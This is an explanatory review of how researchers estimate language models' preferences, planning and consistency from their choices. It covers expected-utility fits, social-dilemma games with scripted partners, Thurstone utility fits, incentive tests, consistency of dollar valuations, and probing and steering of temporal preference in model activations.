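Helzner's model gives each option its own beliefs, derived from its features. He acknowledges that it can represent an ambiguity-averse agent as one with pessimistic beliefs and a high β, and that any departure from expected utility maximisation that the beliefs cannot account for lowers β instead. He therefore draws no conclusion about ambiguity aversion from the urn task. But with 32 features for 30 options, the beliefs can be fitted to almost any pattern of choices. An agent that ranked the claims by description length could get a high β, because the model can assign higher expected utilities to claims with longer descriptions.

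A high β does not even show that the agent prefers better options to worse ones. Suppose an agent always picks the claim with the lowest expected utility. If the model reverses the agent's beliefs, so that a 90% chance of convincing both investigators becomes a 10% chance, and reverses the utility scale to match, the agent's choices become those of a perfect maximizer. Helzner's priors treat the original and reversed versions as equally likely, so this agent would get the same β as one that always picks the claim with the highest expected utility. This is the same ambiguity as between planner and reward, with beliefs in the role of the reward. In the application, a high β therefore shows that the agent ranks the options consistently, but the ranking may be unrelated to expected utility.

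Stated probabilities make the test stricter, because the model cannot adjust them to fit the choices. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, a follow-up on the project's website, gave GPT-4o about 300 choices with stated probabilities at each temperature and combined them with the earlier insurance choices. When each set of choices had its own β, the estimates at temperature 0 were about 70 for the insurance claims and 41 for the stated probabilities. The estimate for stated probabilities was lower at every temperature, although some of the intervals for the ratio of the two include 1. If the two values of β do differ, researchers cannot assume a single β when they use stated-probability gambles to help interpret other choices.

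The follow-up suggests that GPT-4o may handle numerical probabilities less well than descriptions, or that fitting the beliefs may make its choices on the insurance claims look closer to maximising expected utility. The second explanation seems more likely to account for at least part of the gap, since the beliefs can be fitted to make those choices look as consistent as possible. The follow-up also treats the ratio of the two β values as independent of scale. The ratio is independent of the scale of utilities, which both sets of choices share, but it also depends on the prior for beliefs, because pulling the fitted beliefs closer together raises β for the insurance claims and doesn't change it for the stated probabilities.

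A researcher can test conformity to SEU without fitting beliefs by checking its axioms directly. Ellsberg's two pairs of bets are one such check, and the worst-case agent fails it every time. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends generating many synthetic problems of this sort for language models, since they need no answer key, and notes that there are measures of how badly a set of choices violates the axioms. It also warns that coherence is not enough for good behaviour, because an agent can satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and utilities. Helzner (2026) is similarly modest about his own measure in *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed*, describing the framework as "deliberately narrower than a theory of intelligence or rationality".

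Some inconsistencies don't appear in choices. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment with 25,920 calls to four language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models tended to choose the safer of two gambles but, when asked in a separate session to price each one, priced the riskier one higher. Someone who fitted only the choices could find a high β and miss the contradiction.

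## Separating preferences from planning in social dilemmas

Unlike an urn, another player may react to the agent's choice. In a social dilemma, each player does best individually by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off. An agent that contributes little to a fund that benefits both players may be selfish, or it may not have foreseen that the other player will respond in kind next round. It may also have foreseen the response but cared little about later rounds, or it may have contributed little by mistake.

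*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to separate these explanations by estimating preferences and planning together. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that they can't be separated without further assumptions, as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) points out. Abels and colleagues assume a planner with five parameters and a utility function with four. Their choice of games largely determines whether the data can identify all nine.

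### Altruism and noise in people

Economists faced a simpler version of this problem in public goods games, where people contribute more than a selfish player would. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, attributed the extra contributions to random variation and a few altruists. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, designed an experiment to separate altruism from random variation. In each of ten situations, 32 students divided 25 tokens between themselves and a group fund. A student earned 5 cents for each token she kept. For each token she contributed, she earned an internal return of 2 or 4 cents, and every other member of her group earned an external return of 2 to 12 cents. In the usual game, everyone gets the same return, so raising it both lowers the cost of giving and increases the benefit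 to others.

In their basic model, a person values a cent for someone else at α cents of her own and chooses by softmax with inverse temperature β. They estimated α at 0.10 and β at 0.053 for each cent of earnings. For a group of two with an internal return of 4 cents and an external return of 2 cents, the model predicts an average contribution of 10.2 tokens. A selfish person with slightly noisier choices, at β = 0.042, would contribute the same amount. If the external return rises to 12 cents, the altruist's predicted contribution rises to 13.1 tokens and the selfish person's stays at 10.2. The students' actual average rose from 6.7 to 14.5 tokens, which noise alone cannot explain.

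Three students never contributed anything. If they made no errors, their choices fit any α below 1/18, including negative values, so Goeree and colleagues left them out of the individual estimates. All the students made their ten decisions without learning what the others had done, so they had no reason to plan ahead, whereas Abels and colleagues studied a setting that involves planning.

### Three games with announced partners

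In each game, a language model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner. Each round, both players receive 10 tokens and simultaneously choose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns between 0.525 and 0.975 tokens to the contributor, and an amount from the same range to the partner.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players must together contribute at least 5, 10 or 15 tokens. If they fall short, they may both lose some or all of the tokens they kept that round.
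- In the common-pool dilemma, the number is effort spent on extracting a shared resource. More total effort lowers everyone's return per unit, and the resource collapses if the stock falls too low.

Choices also change an environmental score, which players see but which never adds to their earnings. In the public goods game, contributions help the environment in some scenarios and harm it in others. The harmful scenarios separate concern for the partner from concern for the environment, because a player who cares about the partner has reason to contribute, while one who cares about the environment has reason not to.

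Some partners always choose the same number, some copy the language model's last choice, and others punish a selfish choice for one round and then forgive it. The prompt states the partner's rule, and the estimator uses the same rule to calculate what each choice is worth. The researchers therefore don't have to fit the agent's beliefs about its partner, whereas Helzner had to fit beliefs about insurance claims. But they have to assume that the language model understands and applies the rule.

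### Why the weights sum to one

The utility of an outcome with own earnings X, partner's earnings Y and environmental score E is

U = [m·((1 − a)X + aY) − q·|X − Y| + e·E] / 10

The material weight m applies to earnings, and the altruism share a splits that weight between the two players. The share runs from a = 0, where only the agent's own earnings count, to a = 1, where only the partner's do. The equality weight q penalizes a gap in earnings, or rewards it if q is negative. The environmental weight e applies to the score. Abels and colleagues require m + |q| + e = 1.

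Without the requirement that the weights sum to one, the choices could not determine the scale of the weights separately from β, as in the coin-flip example. The choices can determine only the value of a and two exchange rates, q/m and e/m. The rate e/m is the number of tokens that the agent would give up for one environmental unit. Requiring the weights to sum to one gives a single set of weights for each pair of rates.

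Under this convention, a higher β is not by itself evidence that an agent is more consistent. A purely material agent with β = 20 and an agent with m = 0.5, e = 0.5 and β = 40 respond equally sharply to money, so they behave identically in scenarios without environmental stakes. The constraint also makes the weights depend on one another, because a higher environmental weight leaves less for the other two. Abels and colleagues warn that this accounts for part of any negative relation between the estimated weights.

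In some scenarios, altruism (a) cannot be separated from concern for equality (q). While the agent is ahead, every token for the partner also narrows the gap, so choices depend only on a + q/m. An agent with a = 0.5 and no concern for equality then looks the same as one with a = 0.2 and q/m = 0.3. When the agent is behind, choices depend on a − q/m instead. The first agent still weights the partner's earnings at 0.5, while the second weights them at −0.1 and would give up a little of its own earnings to reduce the partner's. The scenarios include starting gaps of 10 and 30 tokens in both directions, so a and q can be estimated separately.

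### Five behavioural parameters

The planner evaluates each choice by adding up the changes in utility it expects, then chooses by softmax. Its parameters are:

| Parameter | Meaning | Choices reveal nothing about it |
|---|---|---|
| β, inverse temperature | How closely choices follow the modelled values | If every choice is a lapse |
| δ, discount factor | Weight on the next round relative to this one | In final rounds, or if ω = 1 |
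| ω, one-step planning | Probability of considering only the current round | In final rounds, or if δ = 0 |
| b, repetition bias | Tendency to repeat the last choice | In first rounds |
| ε, lapse rate | Probability of choosing completely at random | If β = 0 and b = 0 |

The only round in a single-round episode is both the first and the last, so it provides no information about discounting, planning depth or repetition. At δ = 0 the two kinds of planning produce the same behaviour, because an agent that gives the future no weight acts as if it had not considered it.

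In these cases the estimates come from the priors, which favour full planning and little discounting. If every episode had only one round, the fitted medians would be about 0.84 for δ and 0.16 for ω, whatever the agent was like.

### How longer games separate them

Suppose the public goods game lasts two rounds, with an internal return of 0.6 and an external return of 0.9, and the partner copies the agent's last contribution. For each token it contributes in the first round, a selfish agent loses 0.4 tokens now but gains 0.9 next round from the partner's matching contribution. A selfish agent that plans over both rounds without discounting therefore values each contributed token at 0.5. An agent that considers only the current round assigns the same value if its altruism share is 0.69. With β = 30, both agents contribute all ten tokens 78% of the time in the first round.

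The selfish planner and the altruist behave differently in the second round, because the partner can no longer respond. The selfish planner now contributes nothing 70% of the time, while the altruist again contributes all ten tokens 78% of the time. One-round episodes would also distinguish them.

This works only with partners that react. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), simulated agents played against several kinds of partner. When the agents planned two steps ahead instead of one, their cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the agent's last move, rose from 0.470 to 0.947. No other partner tested produced a large change. In the public goods game of Abels and colleagues, planning gives an agent no reason to act differently when its partner always contributes the same amount, unless the agent cares about the earnings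 gap. In the common-pool game, planning affects behaviour even with such a partner, because today's extraction reduces tomorrow's stock.

Comparing the two kinds of partner can also reveal the discount factor. As with the robot, choices alone cannot identify it, so researchers often assume a value such as 0.95, as Abbring and Daljord (2018) explain in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They find that variation that changes future rewards but not current ones generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set, which may contain more than one value.

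The scripted partners supply such variation. Suppose one partner always contributes 5 tokens, and another contributes 5 in the first round and then copies the agent's previous contribution. The agent's first-round contribution therefore has the same immediate result with either partner. With β = 30, each further token changes a selfish agent's log-odds by −1.2 with the constant partner. With the copying partner, the change is +0.15 if δ = 0.5. The difference of 1.35 equals 30 × 0.09 × δ, so it identifies δ once one-round choices have identified β and the altruism share. Abbring and Daljord describe a related argument from earlier work, in which choices in the last period identify utilities and choices in the period before it identify discounting.

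Repeated plays help identify the remaining parameters. In the two-round example, a selfish agent with δ = 0.44 is indifferent between all contributions in the first round, so it picks each about 9% of the time. An agent that never discounts but half the time considers only the current round contributes all ten tokens 39% of the time and nothing 35% of the time. Both average about 5 tokens, so distinguishing them takes repeated plays, which show how differently their choices are distributed. Repeated plays also help separate lapses from a low β, since lapses are as likely to be far from the best choice as close to it.

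Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios for each game. For each combination of language model and instructions, they ran 100 scenarios ten times and the other 400 once. This is a good design for identification, but they acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making. They don't report a parameter recovery test, so we don't know how precisely the nine parameters can be recovered from these scenarios, even if the model is correct.

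### Agents with instructed preferences

Instead of such a test, Abels and colleagues compare their estimates with preferences they asked the language models to adopt. They wrote 24 personas, which are short paragraphs describing what the agent cares about. For example, one cares only about its own earnings, and another wants to balance its partner's earnings with a larger gap between their earnings. They set intended weights for 23 of the personas. The last persona cares about nothing, which weights that sum to one cannot represent. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, all mid-sized and open-weight.

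In an earlier persona experiment, Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, instructed versions of GPT-3.5 to be altruistic, cooperative, selfish or competitive. The altruistic and cooperative versions cooperated more than the selfish and competitive ones, but the data convincingly supported only three of the study's ten hypotheses.

Abels and colleagues can compare numbers as well as orderings. The correlation between intended and estimated values was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma. It was 0.83 in a separate set of fifteen elicitation tasks, in which the language models divided tokens between themselves, a passive recipient and environmental causes. These correlations pool all four preference parameters. The average estimates show where the agreement is good:

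| Parameter | Intended | Estimated, games | Estimated, elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism share | 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| | 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Equality weight | −1 | −0.988 | −0.967 |
| | −0.5 | −0.270 | −0.338 |
| | 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Material weight | 0 | 0.085 | 0.016 |
| | 1/3 | 0.471 | 0.293 |
| | 1/2 | 0.484 | 0.346 |
| | 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |

The method clearly separates the extremes but barely distinguishes intended material weights of 1/3 and 1/2 in the games. These results are averages across different personas, so some individual profiles may still be distinguishable.

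The exchange rates suggest why those two values are so close. A persona with a material weight of 1/2 balances earnings against one other concern, and a persona with a weight of 1/3 balances them against two. Both personas are meant to value one unit of any other concern at one token, so an agent told to balance three concerns would have a material weight of 1/2 if it balanced only earnings and one other. Every intended exchange rate in the study is 0, 1 or −1, or is undefined because earnings don't count, so the high correlations don't show that the method can distinguish a rate of 1 from a rate of 2.

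### When an estimate misses the instruction

Because a persona is an instruction and not a known preference, an estimate that differs from the intended value may be wrong, or the language model may not have followed the instruction. The instructions also don't state the intended values. They tell the agent to find the best balance, which the researchers translate into equal weights. A language model could reasonably treat one environmental unit, which has no meaning outside the game, as worth half a token. Abels and colleagues recognize that a departure from the intended values may come from the agent, from tasks that distinguish the weights poorly, or from a wrong utility function or planner.

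The purely environmental persona has an intended environmental weight of 1, but its average estimates are 0.879 in the public goods game, 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma and only 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma. The language models may have pursued earnings when they could extract a resource, but the common-pool dilemma may also measure this weight poorly. Extracting nothing protects the stock and usually raises the partner's earnings too, so an agent that never extracts could be an environmentalist, an altruist or any mixture of the two. The other games separate these motives. In the public goods game, contributions sometimes harm the environment. In the collective-risk dilemma, an altruist has no reason to contribute beyond the threshold, while an environmentalist does.

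A recovery test could help decide between these explanations. The researchers could simulate an agent with an environmental weight of exactly 1 in the same common-pool scenarios and refit the model. If the estimate were near 0.42, the estimator would be the cause. If it were near 1, the language models' behaviour would be the more likely cause. The researchers could also train a language model on a known utility function, as Buchanan and Foster did for risk aversion, and have it play the games.

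In the elicitation tasks, personas with an intended material weight of 1 have an average estimate of 0.626, and this shortfall probably comes partly from the estimator. One of these personas cares only about other people's earnings. In environmental tasks with no recipient, the utility function gives the agent's own tokens the full material weight, whatever its altruism share. If this persona donates all ten tokens to a climate cause because it has no use for them, the fit can explain the donation only with an environmental weight at least as large as the material weight, although the intended environmental weight is 0.

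### Agents without instructions

Abels and colleagues also ran the three language models without a persona. In the elicitation tasks, all three had an altruism share of about one half, meaning that a token for the recipient counted about as much as one for the model. In every game, the share was close to zero. Their environmental weights were also high in the elicitation tasks and much lower in the games, while their equality weights were near zero in both.

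A failure to plan ahead can't explain this gap. The researchers used the parameters from the elicitation tasks to predict choices in the final round of each game, where there is nothing left to plan. In all nine combinations of language model and game, the agents earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. Some of these final choices may reflect a habit of repeating earlier ones, which the elicitation model doesn't include. This habit can't affect one-round episodes because they have no earlier choices to repeat.

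The results in the other two games need careful interpretation, because selfish choices can look generous. In the collective-risk dilemma, a selfish player may contribute to avoid its own loss, and the contribution also protects the partner. In the common-pool dilemma, a selfish player can earn more by extracting moderately than by extracting heavily, because crowding reduces the return. A language model with almost no estimated altruism can therefore leave its partner well off.

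The gap between the two settings might reflect differences in who or what the choices affected. A language model may put weight on the payoff of a passive recipient but not on that of a partner known to follow a script. The environmental outcome in the elicitation tasks is tokens that go to an environmental non-profit or retire emission permits, while in the games it is a score in experimental units. If a model puts more weight on the donation than on the score, its environmental weight should differ between the settings without any inconsistency. The missing-recipient rule may also raise the elicited environmental weights. If an agent's own tokens count for half the material weight in its choices but the formula counts them in full, the estimated exchange rate for the environment doubles in those tasks.

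People seem to show more continuity between such settings. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that the weight people give to others' welfare, as measured by a standard allocation task, correlates with their cooperation in a sequential dilemma. This is a correlation across people, though, whereas the comparison of three uninstructed language models concerns their level of altruism, which can differ between settings even when the same underlying factor affects both.

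*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence of such a factor. It identifies a direction in a language model's internal activity that affects giving in the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide money. Pushing the activity along this direction raised the average investment in a trust game from 16.4% of the endowment to 43.2%, and pushing the opposite way lowered the average to 2.8%. These changes to the activity had negligible effects on three reasoning questions with numerical answers. So a language model's simple allocations and its strategic play can share a cause, even if a weight measured in one doesn't predict the level of generosity in the other.

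### Which parts of the model improve prediction

Abels and colleagues tested the joint model on held-out scenarios against four simpler versions:

| Version | Preferences | Behavioural parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fixed at intended values | Perfect planning, β = 10,000 |
| B | Fixed at intended values | All fitted |
| C | Fixed at intended values | Perfect planning, β fitted |
| D | Fitted | Perfect planning, β = 10,000 |

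The joint model generally predicted better than all four. Its advantage over B suggests that the language models systematically departed from the intended preferences, but even a small tie-breaking preference can improve prediction considerably. At one of the design's four levels, the environmental stakes are zero, so the purely environmental persona has no reason to prefer any choice and version B must predict random choice, apart from any repetition. With a material weight of just 0.02 and β = 1,000, the joint model can predict a strong preference for money in those scenarios and still treat the environment as almost all that matters in the others.

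Version D shows that preferences alone are not enough, but it is a weak comparison. In the two-round example, a selfish agent who contributes one token too many in the final round loses 0.4 tokens, or 0.04 units of utility. With β = 10,000, this mistake is e^400 times less likely than the best choice, so even one such mistake makes the fit very poor. A more informative version would fit the preferences and β but keep perfect planning, with no repetition or lapses, and none of the four versions does this. The results therefore show that the model must allow for imperfect choices, but not that discounting or one-step planning improves prediction once β is free.

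### Transfer between games

If the fitted parameters describe the agent, they should also predict its choices in a different game. Abels and colleagues used all nine parameters from one game to predict choices in another without refitting, recalculating the value of each choice under the new rules. They compared these predictions with those of version A, which is given the intended preferences and assumes perfect play.

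The transferred parameters predicted the most likely choice more accurately in most comparisons, including every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. They did slightly worse for Qwen in transfers to the common-pool dilemma, and for Muse in the transfer from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game. They also gave the observed choices a higher probability in every case, but the researchers note that this is not very informative, because version A gives almost no probability to any choice except its preferred one. The collective-risk dilemma was the best source for predicting both other games, perhaps because it combines a personal cost of contributing with a shared loss that contributions can prevent.

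Because the preferences and behavioural parameters were transferred together, the comparison doesn't show which of them was informative. Transferring the weights alone and refitting β would help to show this, as would testing a competing model that used the intended preferences with the transferred behavioural parameters.

The estimated weights also correlated between games, generally about as well as they correlated with the intended values and sometimes better. Much of this must come from the personas. An agent told to care only about itself in two games should look selfish in both, so a correlation across 23 personas mainly shows that the instructions affect behaviour consistently across games. However, the equality weights usually correlated more strongly with those from another game than with the intended values, so some departures from the instructions also recur. These may reflect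 how a language model understands an instruction, or an error that the estimator makes in every game.

The games also share much of their wording. Every scenario describes the choice as a contribution to a community or as effort on a community resource, and Abels and colleagues tested only one description of each game and one wording of each persona. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the three larger models cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma when they answered without reasoning, and this depended on how the game was presented, not on its payoffs. Predicting choices in a reworded version of the same game might therefore be harder than predicting them in a different game with similar wording.

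## Whether fitted preferences predict other behaviour

Abels and colleagues used parameters fitted in one game to predict behaviour in another, but in both games the behaviour was choosing a number from 0 to 10. A preference should also affect other kinds of behaviour. Someone who badly wants a holiday, for example, picks it from a list and also works extra hours to pay for it. Researchers can therefore fit a preference to one kind of behaviour and check whether it predicts another. A fitted preference can fail this test even if it predicts held-out choices almost perfectly.

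### From pairwise choices to utilities

A random-utility model explains inconsistent choices by letting the utility of an option vary from one choice to the next. In the version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each outcome's utility follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each choice the agent draws a utility for both outcomes and takes the higher one, so

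P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the agent chooses x 92% of the time. The standard deviations do the work of β, since smaller ones make choices more consistent. As with softmax, the zero and the unit of utility are conventions.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted this model to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each language model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. Larger models had more decisive preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples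 formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and guide what they do. The pairwise choices are good evidence of an ordering, but they can't show that the ordering guides any other behaviour.

### Writing for a preferred reward

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They used seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and left out the most advanced ones because of cost. For each model they fitted Thurstone utilities in four domains: saving people of various religions, people from various countries, and animals of various species, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in each of the 28 combinations of model and domain.

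Some of this accuracy probably comes from differences in the number of people saved, since each outcome in the first three domains combines a group with a number. In the religion domain, every model's top three outcomes saved 1,000 people and its bottom three saved one person. A rule that only compared these numbers would predict many of the choices without any preference between religions. Average accuracy was lowest, at 92.1%, for the policies, which have no such number.

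Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won. Zhou and Ackerman ran each prompt in two versions, identical except that one promised an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other promised one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without seeing the promises, and could declare a tie. The panel chose a winner in 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs.

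If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the text written for the preferred outcome should have won clearly more than half of these. It won 51.2%. The table gives this result along with four comparisons that used the same tasks and the same kind of judging. Each figure is the percentage of wins for the first-named version, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Essays | Abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All | 95% interval |
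|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| Urged to make a great effort against not urged | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |
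| Preferred outcome against a children's hospital | 45.3 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 49.0 | 48.6 | 45.7–51.4 |

Urging the model to make an effort clearly improved its writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but promising an outcome it preferred did so in none. The judges could evidently detect better work, so a failure to notice improvement doesn't explain the null result. The models also took some account of the promises, because they wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful.

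Zhou and Ackerman exclude several other explanations. The models were not already doing their best, because urging them to make an effort readily improved their texts. The prompts that urged effort and the prompts they were compared with both promised funding for a children's hospital. Offering a preferred outcome brought no improvement over the same comparison prompts. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference, so the cause was not a lack of opportunity to consider the offer. Tests with correct answers gave the same result. On a set of programming problems, for instance, the models solved 57.7% with a preferred outcome, 59.5% with a less preferred one and 57.3% with no incentive.

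Zhou and Ackerman also asked whether the outcomes differed too little in utility. If so, the preferred outcome should have won more often where the gap was larger, but it did not reliably do so. This check is weaker than the others because it depends on the size of the utility gaps as well as the order of the outcomes. They elicited the preferences at a sampling temperature of 0 and asked about each pair once in each order, so each pair shows only a clear preference or a split. If a model ranked every outcome consistently, widening all the gaps would keep improving the fit, much as β rose without limit for the agent that never erred. The data would then determine the order of the outcomes well but not the spacing between them. The main comparison doesn't have this problem because it uses only the top and bottom thirds of the ranking.

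The effort comparison only partly answers the ceiling objection. Urging made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. A model that always does what it takes the prompt to ask for could have treated the urging as a request for a fuller report, without having held back any effort that a reward could have drawn out. The harmful outcomes also complicate the claim that utilities don't matter. Zhou and Ackerman picked these outcomes because developers had probably trained models against them, and did not place them on each model's utility scale. The worse texts could therefore come from a trained reaction to harmful content or from a utility far below any in the main comparison.

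The result is still strong evidence that these rankings don't act as rewards for good writing. In the religion and country domains, the preferred outcome often meant saving many more people, so the lack of a detected effect is more striking. The interval extends up to a win rate of 53.6%, so a small effect is possible, but it would be far smaller than the effect of a plain instruction.

Zhou and Ackerman go further and suggest that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports this for one way preferences could affect behaviour, which is by making the model try harder to win something it wants. But a model can also act on a preference ranking directly when someone asks it to allocate money or recommend a recipient. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations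 and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The fitted utilities may therefore help predict advice, which resembles the choices they were fitted to, but not effort.

### Rankings that pass and amounts that fail

Predicting advice may require more than a ranking. To recommend a flight, a system must know whether saving two hours is worth $100 to the traveller. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether language models give amounts that are consistent with one another. The models made these judgements on behalf of a person described in the prompt, such as a traveller whose priority is a low fare, so the results are not direct evidence about the models' own preferences.

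Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one flight, apartment or hotel room. Others named two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model gives $300 as the most a traveller would pay for flight A, which costs $220, and $400 for flight B, which costs $360. Flight A leaves her $80 better off and B only $40, so B would have to become $40 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model gives $70 when asked for this price change directly, no single set of dollar values can reproduce all three answers.

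Ford and colleagues made this comparison and two others. They compared the direct answer for two offers with the sum of the answers along a path through an intermediate offer. They also looked for the dollar values that best fit all the answers together and measured the remaining error. In July 2026 they put 300 questions to each of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and repeated each question 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation.

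Each model answered under nine descriptions of a person, three for each kind of purchase. Five models were inconsistent under all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B under four. The remaining error averaged 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, depending on the model, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions covered only three rooms, rated from half a star to five stars, at prices from $100 to $1,000, so the larger errors may come more from these extreme combinations than from anything about hotels.

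The direct answers disagreed detectably with the maximum prices in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons the two methods favoured opposite offers, so a system would book a different flight depending on which kind of question it used. Disagreements along paths were usually smaller and rarely changed which offer was preferred, but they could accumulate. When Ford and colleagues split a single change, such as a shorter flight, into more steps, the discrepancy for GPT-OSS 120B grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen.

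A test of rankings would miss most of this. Suppose a model values A at $10 more than B, B at $10 more than C, and A at $50 more than C. The ranking has no cycle, so a utility fitted to pairwise choices could predict every choice. But the first two amounts imply that A is worth $20 more than C, not $50. The closest consistent dollar values make the gaps $20, $20 and $40, so each answer is off by $10. Transitivity constrains only the signs of the differences, while a dollar scale also constrains their sizes. High held-out accuracy on pairwise choices, like that of Zhou and Ackerman's fits, therefore does not guarantee that a model can put consistent amounts on the same outcomes.

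Ford and colleagues assume that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, so a dollar always counts the same. Someone with a fixed budget can violate this assumption without contradicting herself. People also state different prices when a question is framed differently, and Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so we don't know whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. The results do show that we can't assume a dollar value obtained with one kind of question holds for another.

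### A discount rate from 27 questions

Researchers also reduce patience to a single number, the discount rate k. In the usual model of human choices, a reward of r dollars after t days is worth r/(1 + kt) today. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, report rates below 0.005 for language models, three to eight times lower than the human rate of about 0.013. A payment of $100 in 30 days is worth $72 today at the human rate and $95 at an eighth of that rate.

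The instrument is a questionnaire of 27 fixed choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later, published by Kirby, Petry and Bickel in 1999. Each choice has a break-even discount rate, at which the two sums are worth the same. This rate is 0.0025 for $49 today or $60 in 89 days, and 0.0010 for $67 today or $75 in 119 days. The 27 choices share only nine break-even rates, and none lies between 0.0010 and 0.0025. Someone who waits for the $60 but takes the $67 at once could have any discount rate k in that range, and the standard scoring assigns the geometric mean, 0.0016. Several language models could therefore all receive exactly 0.0016 even if the most impatient discounted more than twice as steeply as the most patient, so identical scores would not be evidence of a common rate.

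An agent can get this score without discounting. The questions with a break-even rate of 0.0025 or more all have delays of at most 91 days and gains of at least 20%, while those with a rate of 0.0010 or less all have delays of at least 111 days and gains below 14%. An agent that accepts any delay up to 100 days and no longer one, whatever the sums, therefore gives the same 27 answers as a discounter with k = 0.0016. So does an agent that ignores the delay and waits only when it would gain at least 15%.

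New questions easily separate these agents. Offered $67 today or $80 in five years, the agent that ignores delays waits, while the discounter values the $80 at about $20 and takes the $67. Offered $10 today or $100 in 120 days, the discounter waits, while the agent with the 100-day limit takes the $10. Until someone asks such questions, the fitted k only summarises 27 answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave open whether the human discounting formula fits language models. They also found that reasoning before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

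Their second test shows that stable preferences can carry over poorly to a related choice. They offered Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. With no deadline, its preference stayed the same when they swapped the order of the options. They then added a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. The model still picked the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options, and hardly at all on whether the larger sum was $100,000 or $500,000. The discounting formula has no term for a deadline, so no value of k could have predicted this. Larger commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the $20,000 in at least 95% of cases.

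### Looking for the preference inside the model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the temporal preference in Qwen3-4B's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read or change the activity in each. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from this activity whether the model was dealing with the short-term or the long-term option. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time. They also used activation patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. This identified the attention component of layer 24 as one of the most influential. Four methods, including these two, pointed to layers 17 to 35.

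In these layers, time horizons clustered in order of length, from seconds to centuries. The model's internal activity for short-term and long-term preferences overlapped at the end of the user's message, then separated cleanly over the few tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, before it began its answer.

The last step was to push the activity along a direction derived from a probe. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term completion relative to a short-term one by about 3.4, and pushing in the opposite direction made short-term completions more likely. The effect was weak at layer 26, where the probe had been most accurate, so information does not necessarily affect the choice most where it is easiest to read. Probes could also read something quite different from the same region, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, with about 95% accuracy. Successful probing alone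 therefore does not show that the model uses the information.

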